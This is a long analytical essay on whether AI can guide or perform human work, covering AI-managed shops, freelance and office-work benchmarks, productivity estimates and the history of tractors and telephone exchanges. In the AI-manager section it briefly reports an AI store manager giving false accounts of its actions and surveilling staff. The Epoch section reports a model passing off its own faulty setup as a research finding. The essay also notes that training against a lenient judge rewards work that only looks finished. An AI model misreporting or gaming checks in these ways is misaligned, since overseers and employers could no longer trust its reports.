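Voice picking also shows why close monitoring is hard to separate from guidance. The worker must confirm each step before the software gives the next instruction, and each confirmation records when the worker finished. The company therefore gets a record of the worker's speed and pauses without installing anything extra. The system Davidson and Hadshar propose would collect far more, since it needs continuous video and sound.

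Fast-food chains are moving towards having AI direct their staff. In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, 2026). Staff can ask a voice called Patty how to make a menu item, and Patty alerts managers when the drinks machine is running low. The system can also track how often employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. Burger King said the purpose was coaching and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts", but a manager with the counts could still use them to judge people. By November, *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (QSR Web, 2026) was reporting that chains increasingly used AI to track staff productivity, which had raised concerns about surveillance and fairness.

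Workers also lose some control over their work. A picker who follows a route chosen by software can't use a better one they know, and may never learn the layout. That makes the picker easier to replace and weakens their case for higher pay. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might lose some freedom as productivity rises. They think manual wages could rise, but are less sure of this if many office workers move into manual work. Pay might also become more equal, because guided workers could more easily stand in for one another.

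Taco Bell says that workers quit less at its more than 890 restaurants where AI takes drive-through orders, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Defenders of AI at work can cite this, but the AI there takes an unpleasant task off the staff rather than directing them, so it is weak evidence of how workers would respond to an AI that told them what to do all day.

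A better reply to the worry about deskilling is that guidance can teach as well as direct, since the Stanford doctors who practised ultrasound with guidance seem to have stayed faster after they stopped using it. Whether it teaches may depend on whether the employer ever turns it off. Holmes proposes that shop-floor workers help choose the technology, see the sources behind its advice and feel no pressure to accept it. An employer could also delete the recordings once a job is finished. Both safeguards limit Davidson and Hadshar's proposal, because their AI would study the recordings to improve whole industries.

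### Working for an AI manager

The closest things to AI employers in 2026 were two experiments by the start-up Andon Labs. In San Francisco, the company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm.

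Mona's mistakes show what can happen when an AI manages a kitchen it has never seen. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocktaking, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The staff were supplying judgement as well as physical labour, and the café would have run worse without that judgement.

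In San Francisco, staff needed Luna's permission for basic tasks. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a visit when Luna was offline and the employee could not take any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. Two entries in an incident database, both with AI-written summaries, record other problems. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna monitored employees and gave false accounts of what it had done. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker for repeated lateness and that the shop lost a significant amount of money.

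The workers had more protection than these reports might suggest. Andon Labs itself legally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). In The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, employees and the company describe the AI managers as "kind, but sometimes dumb".

People who take single jobs from AI agents may have less protection. The website RentAHuman invites agents to hire people for errands such as inspecting a shopfront, and advertises over 787,000 profiles. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings found in a search at the end of May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Accounts labelled as human posted 676 of the listings, and those labelled as agents or bots posted only 72. About half the tasks required physical action. More than half scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for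 how much a worker had to reveal or do to prove completion, and in 31% the poster asked for proof of identity.

Listings from agents and bots involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks more often than those from human accounts (75% compared with 55%). YeckehZaare treats that difference as a hypothesis, because the agent and bot listings came from only 20 account names. The audit covers only the listings, not what workers did. Over half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled, and nothing in the audit suggests that the agents were teaching anyone a skilled job.

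### A trial of the proposal

A direct test would randomly assign novices to three groups doing the same manual job, such as assembling pumps, with the same tools and materials. One group would have written instructions and videos, another would have AI guidance through a headset, and the third would have an experienced worker giving instructions through the same headset. If the novices with a human coach also stayed far behind skilled workers, the main limit would probably be lack of practice or the difficulty of putting skill into words, rather than the quality of the AI.

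Researchers should count defect-free pumps per paid hour, after subtracting the time spent on repairs, and record injuries and resignations. The trial should last for months, since novices improve with practice anyway. Taking the headsets away at the end would show whether people had learned the job.

The claimed gain is large enough for a small trial to detect. If workers' output varies by 20% of the average, as in one of the studies that Davidson and Hadshar used, a doubling would be obvious with ten people in each group. Detecting a 10% gain would take about 63 people per group. Novices' output probably varies more, so a real trial should be larger.

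The threefold gain from better organisation would be much harder to test. Researchers would have to assign whole factories to AI management and compare them with similar factories that had the same equipment but kept their usual managers. Even then, success in a few factories could not show what would happen if every factory ordered more steel at once.

No firm seems to have published either kind of trial by early December 2026. Andon Labs had no comparison shops, and its agents managed businesses rather than coaching people's movements. Burger King's headsets answer questions about recipes but don't direct each step. *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions* (Williams, 2026) describes a product closer to the proposal, Campfire's Spark, which turns manuals and design files into instructions for workers. Spark was still a preview in October, and experts had to check its guidance.

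Earlier attempts to guide factory workers through headsets mostly stalled. In *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, Alagusundaram (2026) argues that success depends less on the headset than on recognising each piece of equipment and connecting the guidance to its live data. Before trying Davidson and Hadshar's proposal, a factory would probably have to do that work for each machine.

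## The claim that AI could do most human work

Under Davidson and Hadshar's proposal, AI would direct physical work and people would still do it. A bolder claim is that AI could do most human work by itself. The best-known version comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company's mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

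### Tasks, jobs and hours

A system that needs a person to check every step is not highly autonomous, and one that only matches people does not outperform them. The charter does not specify which people a system must outperform. A chatbot might, for example, give better plumbing advice than the average adult but worse advice than any plumber.

"Most work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most hours. If every job consists of ten tasks and AI can do six of them, it can do 60% of tasks but no whole job. If those six tasks take three hours of an eight-hour day, it can do 37.5% of the hours. Counting tasks is the least reliable of these measures, because fixing a tap can be one task or eight depending on who writes the list. The word "valuable" also suggests weighting work by pay, so that an hour of a surgeon's time would count as several hours of a cleaner's.

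Saying that AI could do most human work is also a weaker claim than saying that it will, since firms may leave a capable system unused. Guy Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that American unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026. That is good evidence that AI has not put most people out of work, but weak evidence about what it could do.

AI can also take over tasks without taking over jobs. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that a fifth of surveyed workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, reported by 7.1% of respondents.

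OpenAI now puts less weight on the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of principles that deal more with the present than with a future AGI. But when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, "Greg" (presumably its president, Greg Brockman) said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. That claim was premature by the charter's definition. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office-software workflows, and includes no scores for physical work.

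### Why Mechanize expects full automation

The start-up Mechanize aims to automate every job. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched it in 2025 and estimated that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. According to Fortune, Besiroglu said the company would begin with white-collar work because manual labour would need robots.

The founders think that models fail at jobs mainly because they are unreliable and lose track of long tasks. To fix this through practice, Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which a model attempts a task, software marks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers have used similar methods to make models much better at programming and mathematics. Human brains already do all this work, which shows that a physical system can do it. Wages on that scale also give companies a strong reason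 to keep trying.

The method needs a reliable way to grade the work. Software can check whether a program runs or a spreadsheet adds up, but it can't easily check whether a client would like a bathroom design, and physical work is even harder to simulate.

Besiroglu expects wages to rise in roles that AI can't fill, and points out that people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare. The wage prediction doesn't fit well with a plan to automate every job, because success would eliminate those roles. The other sources of income would be little help to someone who owns nothing and lives in a country with a weak welfare system.

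### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how often AI can finish a freelance project to a standard that a client would accept. It covers 240 projects from professionals on the freelance website Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI system receives the same brief and files as the professional did, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

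When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable's score is equivalent to 38 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) puts the July figure at 16.1%, which would fit 37 of the 230 projects that Scale Labs keeps private.

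The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in those nine months. If they kept growing at that pace, AI would succeed on half the projects by about March 2027. But part of the gain came from a more generous test. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $150 for Fable 5, and the newer systems had up to 24 hours and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. These changes make the test more realistic, but some of them can produce only a one-time gain.

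Even at a 15.8% success rate, trying the AI first might not save a client money. The projects cost $633 on average. If the successes were worth the same as the rest, a client who tried Fable 5 on every project would avoid about $100 in fees per project (0.158 × $633). Spending the full $150 on every attempt would lose money, although many attempts probably cost less. The client would also have to check the work.

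AI work can be hard to check. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% when the true figure was 6.25%. A model trained to satisfy such a judge would learn to produce work that only looks finished, which is a problem for Mechanize's plan too.

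Models did about as well on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes but couldn't playtest a real-time game.

### Reports, spreadsheets and slides

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the freelance projects but did much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. According to Epoch AI, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and an expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

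Most of the difference probably comes from which tasks the tests include. GDPval tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and the instructions supply nearly all the information needed. One task is to make a stage plan for a touring band. The prompt lists which musicians sing, who wears an earpiece, where the drummer's loudspeaker goes and which instruments the bass player will bring. A sound technician would normally have to get this information from the band, but the person who wrote the prompt has already gathered it.

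Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and concluded that high scores would not mean AI could do whole digital professions, because the tests' tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

GDPval scores may also overstate the models' abilities. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote an extended version of the test. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the original tasks and 61.8% on the extended set. Fable 5 came last of five models on the original, with 78.6%, but first on the extended set, with 65.3%. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may simply be harder. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that the original tasks are no longer enough.

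Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which covers the newest models, uses the same tasks but compares models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, against 1600 for a reference model from DeepSeek. By the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer Opus's work to the reference model's about 82% of the time. The ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional.

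### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements in October 2026. All the work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable put so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

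In November, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported newer results. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard on the task of analysing a data centre.

A model that scores 82% can still be far from producing finished work. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95%, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. A fairly small rise in scores could therefore turn many rejected drafts into acceptable ones.

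Epoch's test also understates what AI can do. The researchers removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops each task AI masters will always be left with tasks that AI fails.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known sceptics. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will keep improving and may have effects as large as electricity's, but deny that better models lead directly to machines doing most work. Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do on a good attempt, while employers need reliability. Their example is the bar exam, which models passed long before anyone could trust them with a lawyer's job.

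They also expect that as AI takes over more tasks, more people will spend their time specifying what it should do and supervising the results. If they are right, what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing, because work that AI does cheaply stops being valuable and people are paid for something else.

The tests fit the first argument well, because the models Epoch tested met most of the requirements and still produced work that nobody would accept. But a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months is fast, and it came on complete projects, which sceptics had asked for as a test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades mainly because adoption is slow, which is separate from capability.

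It is less clear whether AI can also supervise. Adding an AI critic improved the freelance projects, so some supervision can be automated. But the automated judge was poor at marking, which suggests that a person is still needed to check the finished work. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people may want to keep control even when a machine could take it.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will matter much to the economy within ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates its effect by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work.

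Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by pay. He assumes that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is 14.4%. The gain in productivity is then

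0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

All three inputs now look old. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, for which firms often had to pay for their own systems, whereas a chatbot subscription is cheap. The 19.9% estimate dates from the time of GPT-4, and in 2025 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that software agents could in theory do the work that takes up 44% of American working hours. The labour saving is harder to update. The gain for customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study works out at only 13% less labour per problem, but fully automating a task saves nearly all of the labour.

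The table shows the effect of raising each input. The values of 50% are illustrative.

| Tasks AI could help with | Share worth doing with AI | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% (Acemoglu) |
| 44% | 23% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 19.9% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 44% | 50% | 50% | 5.9% |

Together, the changes multiply the gain by nine, though no single one makes it large. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

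Company executives give figures in the same range. In an international survey summarised by Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*, executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the previous three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 2% and 6%. These figures are impressions, and Acemoglu estimated a slightly different measure. Orrell also summarises work by Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who finds no acceleration in productivity across the American economy.

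The formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could be AI's largest effects. It is also an approximation for small changes, so a different calculation would be needed if AI did most human work.

### What the remaining work allows

Slow hand movements limit a guided worker, and the work that AI leaves to people limits the whole economy in a similar way. If AI does a share s of all work at no cost and everyone moves to the remaining work, the same number of hours produces 1/(1 − s) times as much.

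If s is 50%, output doubles; at 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. AI that did just over half of all work would therefore satisfy the word "most" in OpenAI's definition but would only about double output. The explosive growth that some forecasters expect requires AI to do nearly all work.

The same limit applies to a single plumber. If each job takes two hours, including half an hour of diagnosis and paperwork, software that took over that half hour entirely would let the plumber do four jobs in the time that three take now. Better software could not add a fifth, because the remaining hour and a half of each job is pipework.

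Even this estimate assumes that the people AI replaces can move into the remaining jobs. If AI did half of all work but only half of the people it replaced could learn those jobs, output would rise by 50% instead of doubling. On the other hand, the formula assumes that people keep buying the same mix of things. If they switched to goods that AI can make for almost nothing, the remaining work would limit output less.

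### How much work is physical

McKinsey found in 2017 that physical activities took up about 30% of American working time, with 18% spent on predictable ones, such as packing boxes on a production line, and 12% on unpredictable ones, such as construction work. Managing people and dealing with customers or colleagues took another 23%. The remaining 47% was spent collecting and processing information and applying expertise.

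The tests of paid work described here all fall mainly within that 47%. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour and projects that need direct contact with a client. GDPval covers only occupations in which at least 60% of the work is non-physical, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Even a perfect score on both would therefore not show that AI could do most hours of work.

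If AI did everything except the 30% of work that is physical, output could rise by a factor of 3.3 at most. If robots then took over the predictable physical work, leaving 12%, the limit would be 8.3. McKinsey estimated in 2025 that software agents could do 44% of working hours and robots another 13%, for a total of 57%, which is most hours. But McKinsey was judging whether existing technology has the abilities each activity needs, and nobody had tested whether it could finish the jobs.

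### What robots do reliably

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a programmed movement on parts that arrive in the same place every time. Newer robots can handle more variety, and a few have worked long enough to show how reliable they are.

Driving is the clearest success. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, and the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Software first took over route-finding from London's taxi drivers, and driverless cars could take over the rest of the job.

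Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that a warehouse robot had placed more than 500,000 items on crowded fabric shelves at about the speed of a person. According to Amazon, the robot could handle about three quarters of the kinds of item in stock, and people handled the rest. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, humanoid robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over 11 months. Figure reported 1,250 hours of running time, or about 72 parts an hour. This was real production work, but it was one short job with familiar parts.

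AI has done much worse at household work. In a 2025 competition run by Stanford researchers, simulated robots had to complete 50 chores, such as tidying and cooking. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores.

These figures are about a year old, and robots have probably improved since, as language models have. But Hansen and Xu's results suggest that even a model designed for robots still has trouble judging how far along a job is.

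The successful robots also work in places that a company has chosen or prepared. Waymo maps a city before it carries passengers there, and Amazon designs its own shelves. A plumber has to deal with whatever previous owners did to the pipes. Repairs in old houses will therefore probably be among the last physical jobs that robots can do reliably, even if factory work is automated quickly.

### From guiding a repair to doing one

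To repair something, a robot would have to identify the object, diagnose the fault and choose a procedure, as a chatbot does when it guides a repair. Success at guiding is therefore some evidence that AI could do the repair, but it doesn't show that AI could do the physical work the person did.

A person following a chatbot's repair instructions still does a large part of the work. When told to "turn the lever a quarter turn", the person works out how to reach past nearby pipes, grip the lever and push harder if it sticks. A robot arm with seven joints that receives new commands 50 times a second would need 1,750 numbers to carry out that six-word instruction in five seconds. Text and photographs contain very little of the tacit knowledge this takes, so a model can learn to give the instruction without learning how to follow it.

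Machines have also been able to guide people through tasks long before they could do the tasks themselves. Satnavs could direct a driver across a city in the mid-2000s, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. Software has guided nurses through heart scans since about 2020, but in the trials a person still held the probe.

Binder may still be right that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. The freelance projects show that current models can't do every remote job. The gap between guiding physical work and doing it could also shrink quickly once developers have enough recordings of robots at work, which is how Waymo's cars improved over millions of miles.

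Failures at guiding repairs are more informative than successes. A live assistant that can't tell whether a person has finished a step would have the same difficulty controlling a robot's hands, and no person would be doing the repair to notice the mistake. A good test would give the same model the same 50 repairs twice, once guiding a novice and once controlling a robot, and count how many were finished each time.

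## The tractor and the telephone exchange

A robot that could finish all 50 of those repairs would still have to spread to homes and firms. That has often taken decades, even for machines that plainly saved labour, such as the farm tractor and the automatic telephone exchange. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that by 1960 tractors had reduced the labour American farms needed by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million full-time workers. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that in 1917 AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. Yet in 1950 fewer than half of American farms had a tractor, and AT&T did not close its last manual exchange until 1978.

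### The adoption curve

The share of people or firms using a new technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so its graph looks like a stretched S. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

p = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here p is the share that has adopted by year t, K is the ceiling at which adoption stops, m is the year when adoption is halfway to the ceiling, and b sets the speed. Each year p grows by about b × p × (1 − p/K). Growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt.

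If everyone eventually adopts, K is 1 and the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially at a constant rate b. As p goes from 10% to 90%, the odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.39/b.

Olmstead and Rhode report that 3.6% of American farms had a tractor in 1920 and 72.3% did in 1959. The odds rose about 70-fold in 39 years, so b is ln(70)/39, or 0.109, and the time from 10% to 90% is 4.39/0.109, or about 40 years. On this curve, tractors reached 10% of farms in 1930 and half of them in 1950, and would have reached 90% in 1970.

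The curve fits the years in between fairly well. It gives 25% for 1940 and 50% for 1950, when the true figures were 23% and 47%. The fit is worse after 1959. By 1969 only 81% of farms had a tractor, compared with 89% on the curve, so the ceiling was probably below 100%. Some farms never needed to own a tractor because they could hire one.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, call the tractor a well-known case of slow diffusion. Forty years is long but not unheard of. One earlier study they cite covered 265 innovations and found that most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% diffusion. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took 4 to 12.

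### Horses and tractors on the same farm

American farms had hardly any tractors in 1910, about a million by 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960. The number of farm horses and mules fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. The table uses figures from Olmstead and Rhode. Its last column shows tractors' share of all pulling power on farms, including that of animals.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of pulling power |
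|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

Tractors spread faster by share of power than by share of farms, because the biggest farms bought them first. Their share of pulling power rose from about 10% to 90% in roughly 32 years. New investment changed faster still, and by the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power farmers added in most years.

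Horses stayed in use so long partly because farmers already owned them. A farmer with a healthy six-year-old team had little reason to get rid of it but did not have to replace it when it died. Breeders expected this and cut back sharply, and the average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still kept draft animals.

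The share of farms with a tractor also rose because the number of farms fell. Tractors let each farmer work more land, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that there were at least 956,000 fewer farms in 1960 as a result. Many of the farms that disappeared probably had no tractor.

### Why farmers waited

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers were right to wait. Farm work takes more labour with horses than with a tractor, so the tractor's advantage depends on wages. Suppose a job takes 100 hours of labour and $50 in other costs with horses, or 40 hours and $80 with a tractor. Horses are cheaper at 40 cents an hour ($90 against $96), but the tractor is cheaper at 80 cents ($112 against $130).

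Real farm wages barely changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half in the next four years, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. The average quality of new tractor models more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Manuelli and Seshadri put the actual wages, prices and quality into a model in which farmers always choose the cheapest mix of horses, tractors and labour, and have no trouble borrowing or finding a tractor to hire. The model closely reproduced the slow spread of tractors. It predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s when they held wages at the 1910 level, and far too few in every decade when they held quality at the 1910 level.

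Some of the model's values were set to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the theory. In the model, the number of horses also fell much faster after 1940 than it really did. A good fit shows that slow adoption could have been sensible, but it doesn't rule out that some farmers lacked credit or information.

Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, explains more specifically what was wrong with early tractors. The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917 and which soon dominated the market, was good at ploughing and at pulling grain harvesters. But it sat too low to drive through growing corn without crushing the plants. A contemporary study found that such tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops.

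A tractor that did 38% of the work replaced few of the horses. The same contemporary study found that a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor couldn't do, and that five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought a tractor therefore had to pay for it and still feed nearly all the horses.

International Harvester solved this with the Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925. It had high clearance and adjustable wheels, and could plough, cultivate and harvest. The company's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and only special funding from the firm's president kept it going.

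Gross found that tractors reached wheat regions before corn regions, as we would expect if the Fordson's limits held back adoption. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership grew faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn regions as in wheat regions, adoption across the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930.

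These results weaken an older explanation based on credit. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929, for every farmer in the corn belt who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't, and blamed a shortage of money. But Gross points out that farmers in North and South Dakota, who grew wheat, were among the earliest buyers, at a time when nearly half of mortgages there ended in foreclosure.

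Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8%, and that the growth of farms explains only about 8% of the rise in tractor adoption between 1920 and 1960. Falls in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explain another 22%. Most of the rest reflects changes over time that they could not measure directly, including better tractors and more knowledge of them.

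Small farms could also use a tractor without buying one. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that 40% or more of tractors did some paid work on other people's land, and owners with small farms were especially likely to take on this work. Other owners bought or rented more land. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded their farms by an average of 120 acres.

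Olmstead and Rhode add that tractors made horses cheaper. By 1925 the real price of a horse was less than half its 1915 level. Land that had grown feed for horses became free for other crops, which lowered the price of feed too. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South, where the horses competed with Caterpillar tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri found that holding horse prices at their 1910 level made almost no difference in their model. Buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one, so cheaper feed may have mattered more.

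The evidence best supports the view that early tractors were not good enough for most farms. All three studies found that improvements mattered a great deal, and Gross's county data show where they mattered. Low wages are the next best-supported explanation, since they explain why farmers were still slow to buy in the 1930s, when better tractors were available.

### Sixty years to replace the operator

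Farmers made millions of separate decisions, but AT&T dominated the American telephone business for most of the twentieth century and made its own equipment. In a manual exchange, a caller told an operator which number they wanted, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. If the other person was on a different exchange, a second operator usually completed the connection. An automatic exchange connected calls with electrical switches that the caller controlled by turning a dial on the telephone.

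Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889, reportedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverting his calls. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, but found that it neither saved money nor improved the service. By 1917 it was good enough for the company to recommend it for large cities. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial models made up 32% of its telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, stayed open until June 1978.

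The logistic curve is a poor guide here. A curve fitted to the 1930 and 1940 figures reaches 10% in 1917, two years before AT&T had any dial telephones.

Feigenbaum and Gross give two main reasons for the delay. The company had organised almost everything else around its operators, and automatic switching saved little in small towns.

Besides connecting calls, an operator timed them, wrote the tickets the company used to prepare bills, and helped callers who didn't know the number or needed the police. AT&T had to find other ways to do all this. It also had to rewire each exchange or sometimes construct a new building, supply new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers in big cities used to ask for an exchange by name and then give four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numerals. AT&T therefore printed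 letters next to the numbers so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm in this position might not automate at all. Each activity, such as billing, depends on a task of its own and on switching. Automating either one saves α/2, and having both manual or both automatic saves β because they fit together. If everything manual would cost 1 before that second saving, then each activity costs

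- 1 − β when both are manual,
- 1 − α/2 when only switching is automatic,
- 1 − α − β when both are automatic.

If α is 0.20 and β is 0.15, the costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the switching makes the service more expensive, even if the equipment is free. Automating everything makes it much cheaper, but the firm has to pay for all the changes together.

By the 1920s AT&T had worked out most of these changes and could repeat them from one city to the next. From then on, how soon a city's service was automated depended mostly on its size. An exchange with Q customers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 125,000 for 500 customers and about a billion for 45,000. Manual service became slow and expensive in big cities, where one call might need several operators. By 1940 AT&T and other companies had automated at least part of the service in 98% of the 50 largest cities that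 Feigenbaum and Gross studied. The figure was 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7% for smaller ones, at a time when more than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas.

Costs probably rose less steeply than that formula suggests, because most possible connections are never used. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the United States grew about tenfold, but the number of calls grew only sixfold. Automatic equipment also suited some small exchanges. Some of AT&T's independent rivals had adopted it early in rural areas, where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

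AT&T also faced little competition, which may have given it less reason to hurry. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulators let the company raise prices to pay for new equipment and its growth depended on removing the bottleneck at the switchboard. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is little evidence of what competition would have done.

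### What happened to the operators

The national change took decades, but each city switched suddenly. After a company spent two or three years preparing an exchange, workers moved the wires from the switchboard to the new equipment in a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these local changeovers to study what happened to the women who did the work. Few occupations employed more American women in 1920 than working a telephone switchboard, and nearly all operators were young, white and born in the United States. After a city changed to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80%.

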